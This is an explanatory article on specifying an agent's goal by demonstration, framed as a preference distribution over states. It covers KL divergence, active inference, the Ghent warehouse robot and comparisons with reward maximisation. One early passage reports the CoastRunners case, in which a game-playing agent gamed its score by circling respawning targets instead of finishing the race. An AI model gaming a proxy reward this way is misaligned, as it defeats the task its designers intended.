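# Giving an agent its goal by demonstration: preferences as a distribution over the states an expert visits

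## What does it mean to give an agent its goal by demonstration?

Giving an agent its goal by demonstration means performing the task, recording it, and having the agent act so that its own future resembles the record. In *Deep Active Inference for Autonomous Robot Navigation*, Çatal, Wauthier and colleagues (2020) did this with a small wheeled robot in a warehouse laboratory at Ghent University. They drove it down the middle of an aisle, recorded the situations it passed through, and made those situations its goal. They didn't write a rule that the middle is good or that shelves are bad. When they later placed the robot at a random spot, facing a random direction, it turned and drove along the middle.

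### States, policies and rewards

A *state* is a description of the agent and its surroundings at one moment, limited to what the agent's model represents. For a robot in an aisle, a simple state might hold its distance along the aisle, its distance from the centre line and the direction it faces. If the description leaves out shelf colour, two moments that differ only in shelf colour have the same state, so a goal defined in terms of states cannot depend on that colour.

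A *policy* is a rule or plan that determines which actions the agent takes. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways researchers use the word, either for a sequence of actions ("left, straight, straight") or for a mapping from states to actions ("when left of centre, steer right").

Follow a policy for a while, count how often the agent is in each state, and the result is the policy's *state distribution*, which some authors call the state marginal or state occupancy. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, a survey of methods that learn from watching an expert, give the usual formula:

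μ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), summed over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives earlier steps more weight, and the factor in front makes the probabilities sum to one. If a robot starts beside a shelf, reaches the middle one step later and stays there, then with γ = 0.9, "beside a shelf" gets a probability of 0.1 and "in the middle" gets 0.9. Weighting a hundred steps equally would give 0.01 and 0.99.

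Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its total *reward*, a number that a designer attaches to each state or action. The designer has to write the reward, which is harder than it looks. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as an example. A driver balances following distance, distance from the kerb and pedestrians, speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could specify these weights with confidence. They reported that in practice engineers tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

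Specifying a goal through a reward sometimes goes very wrong at first. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which researchers used the score as the reward. The score counted targets hit along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players and didn't need to finish the race to do so. Dharna and colleagues think that stand-ins like the score are often unavoidable, because the real objective is too rare an event to learn from or too hard to put into a formula.

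A *demonstration* is a recording of an expert, human or machine, doing the task. It lets the designer show what success looks like without having to define it. A recording of people playing CoastRunners, for example, would presumably have shown much more of the racecourse than of the lagoon. But a recording is only data, so someone still has to decide what the agent should do with it.

### Three uses of one recording

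Suppose the recording from the aisle holds, moment by moment, the robot's state and the driver's steering command.

The most direct way to use the recording is to copy the expert's commands. *Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to output the expert's action in each recorded state. This is ordinary supervised learning, which adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If the driver steered gently right whenever the robot drifted left, the clone will too. The clone learns how the driver reacts to each state, but not where those reactions lead. The training objective has no term for being in the middle of the aisle, so a clone that drifts into a state missing from the recording has no goal to steer back towards. Burnwal and colleagues call such policies "very fragile" for this reason. Copying can also fail when the learner's body differs from the demonstrator's. In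 their example, a robot with a low top speed cannot learn from a fast one by repeating its actions.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* treats the expert's commands as evidence of a purpose. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the method's pitfalls, use the example of a car. Suppose we know the positions the car can be in, the available control signals and how the car responds to them, and we have a record of an expert driving it. We then infer a reward function under which that driving would be optimal or nearly so, and an agent can maximise that reward in its own way. Abbeel and Ng thought this approach natural because the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a reward for keeping clear of shelves still applies in a wider aisle, even though it would no longer make sense to copy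 the driver's exact steering there.

Nobody observes the expert's reward. A driver who keeps to the middle may be avoiding the shelves or taking the straightest line to the far end, and the same recording fits both. Burnwal and colleagues describe the problem as ill-defined, since many reward functions can explain one policy. The choice of reward matters because an agent that maximises its clearance from the shelves could succeed by parking in the middle and staying there. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a policy that performs about as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, without necessarily recovering that reward. It does this by matching averages of chosen features of the visited states, such as time in the middle lane, which is already close to treating the visited states themselves as the goal.

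The Ghent group's robot uses *state-distribution matching*. The recording supplies a *preference distribution*, the probability distribution over states that the agent tries to bring about, which reflects where the driver went and in what proportions. If the driver spent 90 per cent of the time near the centre line, the agent should do the same, using whatever actions get it there. A parked robot would match badly if the state includes distance along the aisle, because the driver covered the whole length.

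A distribution over states leaves out the steering commands. A slow robot can therefore learn from a fast one, as long as speed is not part of the state, and Burnwal and colleagues found that researchers turn to matching state distributions when the expert and the learner move differently. The distribution also leaves out the order of events. A robot that reversed down the aisle with its camera still pointing forwards would pass through the driver's positions and headings from last to first and count as a perfect match. The driver's reasons are missing too, so the middle of the aisle gets a high probability whether the driver was there out of caution or habit.

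### Measuring the mismatch

An agent with a preference distribution needs some measure of how far a plan would leave it from that distribution. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

For each outcome, we take the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's, multiply it by P's probability, and add up the results. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the total as the information lost when Q is used in place of P. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

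Sort the robot's positions into just two, middle and side. The driver's record gives the middle 0.9 and the side 0.1. The robot is weighing a plan that would give them 0.5 each. With the plan as P and the driver's record as Q,

D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37, so the order matters. The Ghent group put the plan first, which heavily penalises plans that lead where the driver seldom went. If the driver had never gone to the side, so that its probability was zero, any plan with even a slight chance of ending there would score infinity. A plan that kept the robot in the middle 99 per cent of the time would score about 0.07, because staying in the middle more often than the driver did also counts as a mismatch.

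### Active inference

The Ghent group took this way of writing goals from *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience. According to the theory, an agent keeps a model of how the world produces its sensations and works to reduce surprise, either by revising the model or by acting so that less surprising things happen. Its goals are a probability distribution over states or observations, with high probability on the ones it prefers, so it needs no reward function. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) explain that the agent computes, for each plan, the KL divergence between the states its model predicts and the states it prefers. It then adds the plan's expected ambiguity, which is how unpredictable its observations would be in the states the plan leads to. The sum is the plan's *expected free energy*, and the agent favours plans for which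 this is low. Mazzaglia and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning the reward belongs to the environment, whereas an active inference agent carries its preferences into any environment.

Such a distribution can take different forms. Torresan and colleagues built agents that had to cross a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one. Some had a hard preference, with nearly all the probability on a single square, and others had a soft one that spread the probability by distance. Some also had a timetable, meaning a separate distribution for every time step. A count of where a driver spent the time is a soft preference with no timetable. All ten agents with hard preferences and a timetable reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents without a timetable were less reliable, but they found all six shortest routes, and Torresan and colleagues suspect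 that they would cope better with a blocked path.

### What "expected" can mean

Writers on active inference often say that an agent "expects" to reach its preferred states. Çatal and colleagues write of "prior expectations about the states it will reach". In ordinary English an expectation is a forecast, and in the aisle it matters whether the word means a forecast, a record or a wish.

When the robot is close to a shelf and facing it, its *world model*, a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, gives a high probability to a camera view full of shelf if the robot drives straight on. In that sense, the robot expects the shelf. But the driver's recording contains hardly any such views, so the preference distribution gives them a low probability. They are unexpected relative to the recording, which here means unwanted. The robot turns because driving on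 scores badly when the view it predicts is improbable under the preference distribution, and turning scores better.

The notation makes the senses easy to confuse. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) points out that this literature uses P(o) both for the observations an agent prefers and for those its model predicts, though the two usually differ. The derivation by Çatal and colleagues switches from prediction to preference in one line, replacing the probability of a state under a given plan with a "global prior" over preferred states, which is the same for every plan.

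Some theorists think that desires in a brain are predictions, so the two cannot be confused. On their account, a hungry rat expects not to be hungry later, so it expects to press the lever, and this expectation makes it press. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that a belief should change when it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire calls for the world to change. Someone reaching for a mug has to register that their hand is not there yet while still wanting it there, and a single prediction cannot represent both. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on assessing agency in AI systems, defends the theory by arguing that it already treats beliefs and preferences as separate parts of the model.

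That last description fits the warehouse robot, whether or not it fits brains. Its forecasts come from trained neural networks and its preferences from a stored distribution, and an engineer could replace the preferences without retraining the networks.

The designers turn the driver's behavior into the robot's goal by using the recorded distribution of states as the robot's preferences. This choice does not follow from the mathematics. They have to specify some preferences because, as Torresan and colleagues note, active inference agents generally cannot learn what they should do. Using the record is reasonable when the aisle is empty and the driver keeps to the middle on purpose, but Çatal and colleagues left open how to define the preferred states for more complex tasks.

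## How did a warehouse robot get its goal from a drive down the aisle?

A year before the warehouse robot, the Ghent group tried the idea on the mountain car, a standard toy problem in reinforcement learning. A car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it has to back up the opposite slope first and use the momentum. Çatal, Nauta and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Policy Selection Using Active Inference*, made this harder by hiding the car's speed from the agent and giving it only a noisy reading of the car's position.

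### Five drives up a hill

The group first trained a world model on a car that throttled more or less at random. The model learned to describe each moment with a *latent state*, a list of numbers (eight in this case) whose meanings nobody chose in advance. Someone then drove the car up the hill by hand five times, each from a different starting position. The group used these runs to extract a preference distribution over latent states for every time step.

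The distribution is broad in the early steps, because the five runs began in different places, and narrows to a peak at the hilltop, where they ended. So the agent had a timetable, like some of the grid-world agents that Torresan and colleagues built, though a loose one. This probably helped, because a broad distribution only slightly penalizes backing away from the hill at the start.

The agent imagined random sequences of actions, and the sequences that reached the top had the lowest expected free energy. The group also trained a policy network to keep expected free energy low. They report that the car then reached the top consistently from any starting position, though they give no figures.

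Çatal and colleagues also claimed that a designer who has a reward but no expert can convert the reward into a preference distribution "by putting more probability density on rewarding states". The mountain car's reward is +1 at the top and zero everywhere else. They used a bell curve centred on the states in which the car is at the top after time step 100, and again the imagined runs that reached the top scored best. But they had to choose the deadline and the width of the bell curve themselves, because the reward doesn't determine either.

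There is a more general recipe. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) describes preferences as exponentiated rewards:

P(s) ∝ exp(R(s))

Each extra unit of reward makes a state e ≈ 2.7 times as probable. Suppose the hilltop is one of 100 possible states and the other 99 have a reward of 0. With a reward of 1, the hilltop gets a probability of 2.7 per cent, which is too weak a preference to serve as a goal. With a reward of 10, it gets 99.6 per cent. An agent that maximises total reward would behave the same way in both cases, but for an agent that matches a distribution, the units of the reward determine how strongly it prefers the hilltop.

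### From camera images to 128 numbers

A camera image of a warehouse aisle contains far more information than a position reading, and nobody could list its relevant features by hand. Çatal and colleagues therefore let the robot's world model learn its own description again. They drove the robot, a Kuka Youbot base with a camera on the front, up and down the aisles for two hours, recording images and velocity commands. They trained the model on one data point every 200 milliseconds, about 36,000 in total. They did not use the camera's depth sensing.

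Three neural networks make up the model:

- The encoder takes the latest image, the previous latent state and the last action, and outputs the current latent state. This consists of 128 bell curves, each with its own mean and width.
- The transition network has to predict the same latent state from the previous state and action alone, without seeing the image.
- The decoder turns a latent state back into an image.

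The group trained all three together by minimising *free energy*, which for one time step is

F = D(encoder's state ‖ transition network's state) − ln P(image | state).

The last part is large when the decoder reconstructs the image badly, so reducing it makes the 128 numbers hold useful information about the scene. The divergence is large when the transition network's prediction differs from the encoder's estimate based on the image, so reducing it trains the model to predict where actions lead. After a million training updates, the model could start from one latent state and predict what the camera would show if the robot turned left.

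The warehouse robot's preferences came from the latent states it passed through while someone drove it down the middle of the aisle. Nothing in this formula refers to the middle. Those preferences affected only the robot's choice of plan, whereas *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021), a survey by Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, describes robots whose preferences drive both their estimate of the current state and their actions.

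The group did not report how wide the robot's preference distribution was, and width matters a great deal. If two bell curves have the same width σ and their centres are a distance d apart, then

D = d² / 2σ².

Making both curves ten times narrower multiplies the divergence by a hundred. In a second mountain-car experiment in *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference*, Çatal, Verbelen and colleagues (2020) used a single bell curve of width 1 around the last state of a manual drive. They warned that a very narrow curve makes the divergence so large that the agent ignores uncertainty. A very wide curve gives probability to neighbouring states, so the agent may settle for one of those.

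### The score for a plan

Free energy concerns images that the robot has already received. To choose an action, the robot needs a score for images that it hasn't received yet, and this is the expected free energy. For a plan π at one future time step, the definition is

G(π) = E[ ln Q(s | π) − ln P(o, s | π) ].

Q(s | π) is the model's forecast of the latent state s if the robot follows the plan. P(o, s | π) is the joint probability of that state and an observation o, and E means the average over everything the model predicts might happen. Since the observation depends only on the state, the joint probability splits into P(o | s) times P(s | π), and the formula becomes

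G(π) = D( Q(s | π) ‖ P(s | π) ) + E[ −ln P(o | s) ].

Read literally, this gives the robot no goal. P(s | π) is the probability of reaching a state under the plan, and Q(s | π) is the model's estimate of that probability. If the estimate is good, the divergence is close to zero for every plan, and the robot would choose whichever plan leads to the most predictable images, which might well mean driving up to a blank wall.

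The switch from prediction to preference happens here. Çatal and colleagues put P(s), the preference distribution from the drive down the middle, in place of P(s | π), which gives

G(π) = D( Q(s | π) ‖ P(s) ) + E[ H(P(o | s)) ].

The two terms are the divergence from the preferred states and the expected ambiguity. H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. *Learning Generative State Space Models for Active Inference* (Çatal, Wauthier and colleagues, 2020), a longer journal article about the same robot, calls the divergence *risk*. The demonstration affects the robot's behaviour only through P(s).

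Current versions of the formula often have one more term. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives expected free energy as risk plus ambiguity minus *novelty*, where novelty is how much the agent would learn about its own model's parameters by following a plan. The warehouse robot finished learning before it started planning, so it would have had no use for novelty. The group proposed, as future work, that the robot keep learning from its own driving.

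### Imagining three ways to drive

The robot could choose among three simple policies: drive straight, turn left and turn right. At every decision it went through the same loop.

1. Starting from the current latent state, the transition network imagines following each policy for 10, 25 and 55 steps. At 200 milliseconds a step, that is 2, 5 and 11 seconds. It does this five times for each plan, because its forecasts are partly random.
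2. For each future step, the planner fits a bell curve to the five imagined states and measures its divergence from the preference distribution. It also measures how much the imagined images vary.
3. It adds these numbers up over all the steps to get the plan's score.
4. The robot carries out the first action of the plan with the lowest score, takes a new image and begins again.

None of the imagined plans includes a turn followed by a straight stretch. The robot can still turn and then drive straight, because it takes only the first action of each plan before planning again. Turning scores best when it faces a shelf, and driving straight scores best once it faces down the aisle.

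The score is a sum over time steps, so a plan of 55 steps will usually get a higher total than one of 10, and Çatal and colleagues do not explain how they compared plans of different lengths. They also trained the model on clips of only ten steps, or two seconds, and then used it to predict eleven. They acknowledge that the model "cannot actually predict accurately far in the future". It had learned that aisles are straight and how to avoid obstacles, but it couldn't tell one aisle from another.

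The planner also multiplies ambiguity by a number that the designers choose. In the second mountain-car experiment, this number determined whether the agent found a plan that worked. The agent preferred the hilltop at every moment, so any time spent backing away from the hill counted against a plan. A car starting at rest can't get up the hill by immediately throttling to the right, but the divergence alone still favoured doing that. When Çatal and colleagues multiplied ambiguity by 10, the extra weight on predictability led the agent to back up first, though its preferences hadn't changed.

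The warehouse robot's multiplier on ambiguity was 1,000, so the robot was trying to keep ambiguity low as well as match the driver's record. This doesn't establish that ambiguity decided where the robot turned, because a divergence summed over 128 numbers can also be very large.

There is also a gap between the ambiguity in the formula and the quantity that the planner calculates. The formula asks how uncertain the image would be if the robot knew its state. The planner measures the total spread of the imagined images, H(o), which is larger:

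H(o) = H(o | s) + I(o; s).

I(o; s) is the information that the image would give the robot about its state. Çatal and colleagues note that they are therefore minimising an upper bound on expected free energy. As a result, the planner penalises plans for being informative, although active inference agents usually seek information. This probably did little harm in a straight aisle, where one look is enough to find the middle. It would matter more for a robot that had to look around to work out where it was.

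### What the trials showed

The group describes one of the trials from random starts in detail, with the images the robot imagined for each of its three options, and adds further examples in a supplement and a film. When the robot reached the end of the aisle, it turned around. Their only evidence about disturbances is a single sentence saying that after a push the robot "will again recover and continue to the middle of the aisle". A push leaves the robot off the centre line, where many of its trials also began.

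The warehouse demonstration shows that the method can work, but Çatal and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran, how many succeeded, or how far the robot strayed from the centre line. They also didn't test another method in the same aisle for comparison. The later journal article repeats the warehouse demonstration without adding numbers. It does compare the active inference agent with DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on two simulated tasks, the mountain car and a car-racing game. In the racing game, the active inference agent earned high rewards after training on 10 episodes, while DQN needed far more driving before it earned much.

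The three policies also supplied part of the goal. None of them was to stand still, so a robot that had reached the middle of the aisle had to keep moving whatever its preferences were. The experiment therefore can't show whether the robot would have parked there if it could. A parked robot facing down the aisle would see much the same view as the driver did, but its latent state might still have differed from the driver's, because the encoder also takes in the last action and the driver was moving.

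The problem is easier to see in the racing game, where Çatal and colleagues used the first frame of a run as the agent's preferred observation because the car always starts in the middle of the road. A car that stayed on the starting line would keep exactly that view. The agent raced because it could only go forward, left or right. It also got round corners, even though its preferences contained only straight road, and it cut the shallow ones to get back to a straight stretch sooner. A designer would not have predicted the racing from the preference distribution alone, and might not have predicted the shortcuts.

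### Where later robots get their preferences

In the original paper, Çatal and colleagues called both defining preferred states and choosing candidate policies "an open research challenge" for harder tasks. The journal article gives two reasons why preferred states are hard to define. Someone has to obtain an example of the preferred observation before the model can convert it into a preferred state. And if the model keeps learning, the 128 numbers can change meaning, so a stored preference comes to represent a different situation. Defining preferences over observations would avoid this, but Çatal and colleagues considered that impractical for camera images.

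Researchers have since tried other sources of preferences, and none of the four systems described here stores one fixed distribution from an expert's drive. In the simplest alternative, the designer writes the preferences. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) does this for a vehicle approaching places where a pedestrian may be hidden, using a distribution over observations that favours moving forward and avoiding collisions. Its score also rewards informative views, including those the vehicle gets by peeking around whatever is blocking its view.

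In *R-AIF*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2024) thought that handmade preferences were impractical for realistic tasks in which the agent has to work from camera images. They also thought a goal state alone was a poor guide, because it leaves nearly everything on the way there equally unwanted. They therefore trained a network to output a preferred next state at every moment. The network learns from a small set of demonstrations and from the agent's own successful attempts, so the preferences change as the agent improves. In *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret*, Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026) developed this approach further with five demonstrations per task and a reward, and tried it on two real robot arms.

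*Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (Yokozawa, Fujii and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest successor to the warehouse robot, a wheeled TurtleBot tested in a room of about 4.7 by 6.3 metres. Its preference is a single photograph of the place it should reach. A plan scores higher the more its predicted images resemble the photograph, as measured by a network trained to estimate how far apart two views are. A user can therefore give the robot a new destination after training by showing it a different picture.

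Human driving now influences which movements the robot considers, while the photograph determines where it is trying to go. Yokozawa and colleagues steered the robot around the room for 100 minutes with no particular destination. They used the recording to train a *diffusion policy*, a network that starts with random action sequences and gradually removes the noise from them. The policy generates eight sequences at a time, and the robot carries out the first half of the one with the lowest expected free energy.

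Yokozawa and colleagues reported performance figures, which are missing for the warehouse robot. Their robot reached the goal in 75 per cent of 36 trials, with about 0.8 collisions per trial, and took about five seconds to make each decision. Two existing navigation systems, FlowNav and NoMaD, reached the goal 50 and 8 per cent of the time. When the researchers added stools that their robot had not seen in training, its success rate fell to 37.5 per cent over 16 trials.

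Yokozawa and colleagues also tested a version that scored plans only by resemblance to the photograph, with no credit for gaining information. When the first view made the robot's location clear, this version did slightly better than the full system, succeeding in 78 per cent of trials against 72. But in trials where the robot started facing a row of similar black chairs, which left its location unclear, it succeeded only 28 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for the full system. Unlike the warehouse robot, the TurtleBot could stay in place, and in the example they illustrate, the version without information-seeking mostly did.

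## When does a distribution over states do the work of a reward?

Exponentiating a reward turns it into a preference distribution, and the conversion also works in the other direction. With U for the reward, which is also called the utility, and Z for the total that makes the probabilities sum to one, the distribution is

p(s) = exp(U(s)) / Z

Taking logarithms gives U(s) = ln p(s) + ln Z. Since ln Z is the same for every state, it doesn't affect which of two equally long plans is better, so we can drop it and use ln p(s) as the reward.

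For example, a warehouse aisle might be divided lengthwise into three strips, with a demonstrator spending 5 per cent of the time in the left strip, 90 per cent in the middle and 5 per cent in the right. If the reward per time step is the natural logarithm of the fraction of time spent in each strip, the rewards are −3.00, −0.105 and −3.00. An agent that maximises its total reward will stay in the middle.

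### Why the logarithm?

We could also use p itself as the reward, since it ranks the strips in the same order. The choice matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the record gives 90 per cent to the middle of the aisle, 9 per cent to being close to a shelf and 1 per cent to touching one. The robot can either pass close to a shelf for certain, or try a manoeuvre that has a 40 per cent chance of ending in the middle and a 60 per cent chance of ending against the shelf. With p as the reward, the manoeuvre averages 0.37 and the safe pass 0.09, so the robot tries the manoeuvre. With ln p, which penalises rare states much more heavily, the averages are −2.81 and −2.41, so it chooses the safe pass.

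Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, proved that the logarithm is the only option if utilities meet three conditions. They must be real numbers, a more probable event must have a higher utility, and utilities must add up. In their example, the utility of coffee and a croissant is the utility of the coffee plus the utility of the croissant given the coffee, apart from a constant. The probabilities of the same two events multiply, and only a logarithm turns products into sums, so

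U = α ln P + β,

where α is any positive number and β is any number at all. The proof assumes that more probable events are more desirable, which need not be true of a driver with bad habits. It also leaves α, the scale of the utilities, undetermined.

### Utility as description length

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) makes the same conversion in an argument about data compression. An efficient code gives short strings to common things. Morse code, for example, uses one symbol for "e" and four for "q". The ideal length for a state with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a code fitted to the demonstrator's record would use 0.15 bits for the middle strip and 4.32 for either side. Maximising expected ln p is therefore the same as minimising the average length of the world's description in that code. For example, building a house shortens the description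 of a building site if the code was designed for sites that probably have a house on them.

A state with a short string isn't necessarily simple. When a commenter asked about someone who wants a wall with as many holes as possible, johnswentworth suggested a code that gives smooth walls even longer strings than walls full of holes.

Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed out that a utility such as the number of paperclips has no upper limit, whereas no description can be shorter than zero bits. The reply was that the problem disappears if there are finitely many states, and that otherwise we can let the probabilities add up to infinity and compare only differences in description length. A distribution estimated from demonstrations always adds up to one, so it avoids the problem, but it is bad at expressing the goal of getting ever more of something. If the demonstrator made between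 eight and ten deliveries a day, twenty deliveries would have almost no probability, and the agent would avoid making that many.

The commenter localdeity objected to equating optimising with compressing. Suppose someone likes three quarters of all the states that 100 bits can describe and hates the rest. Satisfying this person shortens the description of the state only from 100 bits to 99.58, however strong the hatred is. johnswentworth answered that the size of a utility has no meaning on its own, because multiplying a utility function by 0.00001 leaves the preferences it represents unchanged.

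Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant leaves the preferences unchanged but changes the distribution, as it did for the hilltop. If we halve the three rewards in the aisle and convert them back, the demonstrator's 5, 90 and 5 per cent become 16, 68 and 16. If we double them, we get 0.3, 99.4 and 0.3. An agent that maximises expected ln p stays in the middle in all three cases, so the argument about description length still holds. But an agent that tries to match the distribution would spend 32 per cent of its time at the sides with the halved rewards, 10 per cent with the original ones and 0.6 per cent with the doubled ones.

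### Maximising and matching

Let q be the agent's own state distribution and p the demonstrator's. The KL divergence splits into two parts:

D(q‖p) = −Σ q(s) ln p(s) − H(q)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the *cross-entropy*, which is low when the agent visits states that the demonstrator visited often. H(q) is the entropy of the agent's own distribution, which is high when it spreads its visits widely. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising expected ln p and entropy together. Here are three ways of driving down the aisle:

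| Policy | Expected ln p | Entropy H(q) | Divergence D(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the middle | −0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| In the middle 99% of the time | −0.134 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Copies the 5/90/5 proportions | −0.394 | 0.394 | 0 |

The reward maximiser prefers the top row and the matcher prefers the bottom row. If the demonstrator drifted to the sides through inattention, the maximiser drives better than the demonstrator, while the matcher reproduces the drift. If the demonstrator moved aside to let people pass, the maximiser loses that useful behaviour, although the matcher may not move aside at the right moments either.

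*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) simulates the same contrast with a preference distribution that has two humps. The maximiser puts nearly all its probability close to the highest point, while the matcher reproduces both humps almost exactly.

Matching a distribution can express some goals that a reward on states can't. Suppose we want a guard robot to divide its time equally between three aisles. If all three aisles have the same reward, staying in one of them is as good as patrolling. If one has a higher reward, staying there is better. A preference of one third for each aisle makes an even split the unique best outcome.

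People sometimes seem to match too. In experiments where one option is rewarded 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, the best strategy is to choose the better one every time, but people often choose the worse one about a tenth of the time. Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent minimising a divergence would do the same, and that the extra exploration could help in a changing environment. Their explanation requires the desired distribution over the two options to be 90 to 10. Exponentiating the average rewards, 0.9 and 0.1, gives 69 to 31 instead, so the undetermined scale matters here as well.

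### When the difference disappears

Maximising and matching agree when the preference distribution is sharply peaked. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) sets the preferences proportional to exp(βR), where R is the reward and β measures how strongly the agent prefers high-reward states. The divergence is then

D(q‖p) = −β E[R] − H(q) + a constant.

As β grows, the expected reward gains weight relative to the entropy, which stays within the same bounds. In the limit, the distribution peaks on the states with the highest reward, and the plan with the lowest expected free energy also maximises expected reward. A driver who spent 10 per cent of the time at the sides does not provide a distribution as peaked as this, though one who never left the middle strip would.

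The two also agree when every available plan has the same entropy, because then only expected ln p can differ between plans. johnswentworth shows how to make the entropies equal by redescribing the situation. Suppose an agent can settle some matter by tossing a coin or by rolling a die, which has more entropy. We can instead say that both always happen and the agent only chooses which one counts. Both choices then have the same entropy, and if the target distribution treats all results of the unused device as equally likely, minimising the divergence leads to the same choices as maximising utility.

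The warehouse robot is close to this case, because its planner compares the forecast with the preferences separately at each future time step. If the robot could predict exactly where each plan leads, every forecast would put all its probability on one strip and have zero entropy. A step in the middle would score 0.105 and a step at the side 3.00, so the robot would choose the middle every time, as a reward maximiser would. It would reproduce the demonstrator's wobble only if it chose its plans partly at random, or if it compared its visits over a whole run with the record.

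### Reversing the divergence

With the demonstrator's distribution first, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln( p(s) / q(s) ).

Copying the proportions still scores zero, but always staying in the middle now scores infinity, because the demonstrator spent 5 per cent of the time in a strip the agent never enters. Spending 99 per cent of the time in the middle scores 0.14. This version penalises an agent for not going where the demonstrator went, whereas the Ghent group's version penalises it for going where the demonstrator didn't.

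The order of the two distributions can determine whether a robot hits something. Suppose a pillar stands in the middle strip. The demonstrator passed it on the left 49.5 per cent of the time, passed it on the right equally often, and brushed against it the other 1 per cent. The robot can only keep left or spread its visits evenly over all three strips, and it chooses the policy with the lower score. With the robot's distribution first, keeping left scores 0.70 and spreading out scores 0.91, so it keeps left. With the demonstrator's first, keeping left scores infinity and spreading out scores 0.36, so the robot spreads out and hits the pillar a third of the time.

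### Peaked preferences and timetables

Torresan and colleagues compared hard (peaked) and soft (spread-out) preferences, with and without a timetable, on their grid of nine squares. They ran ten agents with each of the four combinations for 200 episodes. The agents always knew which square they were on but had to learn where their moves led. Each episode allowed four moves, which gives 256 possible plans, only six of which end in the target corner.

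With a timetable, agents with soft preferences took longer to learn than those with hard ones, and some still failed occasionally after episode 17. Without a timetable, success fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60 per cent of the agents reaching the corner in most later episodes. Torresan and colleagues report that soft preferences did slightly better here, with agents spending 15 per cent of their time on the target square, against 14.2 per cent for agents with hard preferences. The maximum possible was 20 per cent, because the corner was four moves away and an episode had five steps, including the start.

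The agents without a timetable sometimes gave good scores to plans that missed the corner. Torresan and colleagues attribute this to the divergence. When an agent has rarely tried a plan, its forecast of where the plan leads is spread over many squares. The divergence from a peaked preference is smaller for a spread-out forecast than for a confident forecast of the wrong square.

This effect can be large. Suppose a hard preference gives 0.92 to the corner and 0.01 to each of the other eight squares. A confident forecast of a wrong square scores 4.61, and a forecast spread evenly over all nine scores 1.91, where lower is better. Without a timetable, even a successful plan spends three steps on squares that count as wrong, so its total is about 13.9. An untried plan with an even forecast at every step totals only 7.6. With a timetable that fits the successful plan, that plan's total drops to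 about 0.3, far below the untried plan's. Soft preferences also help, because squares on the way to the corner then add less to the total.

The entropy term, which made the matcher reproduce the demonstrator's variety, here rewards the agent for not knowing what will happen. The divergence is the same whether a forecast is spread out because the agent would vary its behaviour or because it can't predict the outcome. Torresan and colleagues point out a benefit, which is that an agent that tries a plan with an uncertain outcome learns where it leads. The agents with timetables settled on a single route and learned less about the rest of the grid. This is the basis for the suggestion that agents without timetables would cope better with a blocked path, which Torresan and colleagues didn't test.

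They compare soft preferences with rewards that give frequent feedback, and timetables with reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning. Specifying a preference distribution poses much the same design problem as writing a reward.

### Expected free energy as a value function

A timetable requires someone to decide in advance where the agent should be at each step. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) instead made preferences depend on the current situation. They first connected expected free energy to reinforcement learning's *value function*, the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards.

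A value function has a recursive property. The value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the value of the state that follows. Shin and colleagues showed that expected free energy, G, has the same property with the sign reversed, since agents minimise it:

G(sₜ) = min over actions of E[ −Rₜ + G(sₜ₊₁) ]

The reward for one step is

Rₜ = ln p(oₜ₊₁) + ln q(sₜ₊₁ | oₜ₊₁) − ln p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

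Here ln p(oₜ₊₁) is the log-probability of the next observation under the preferences. The other two terms compare how sure the agent is of the next state after seeing the observation with how sure it was before. On average they equal the information the observation provides, so they act as a bonus for gaining information. An engineer can give this reward to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

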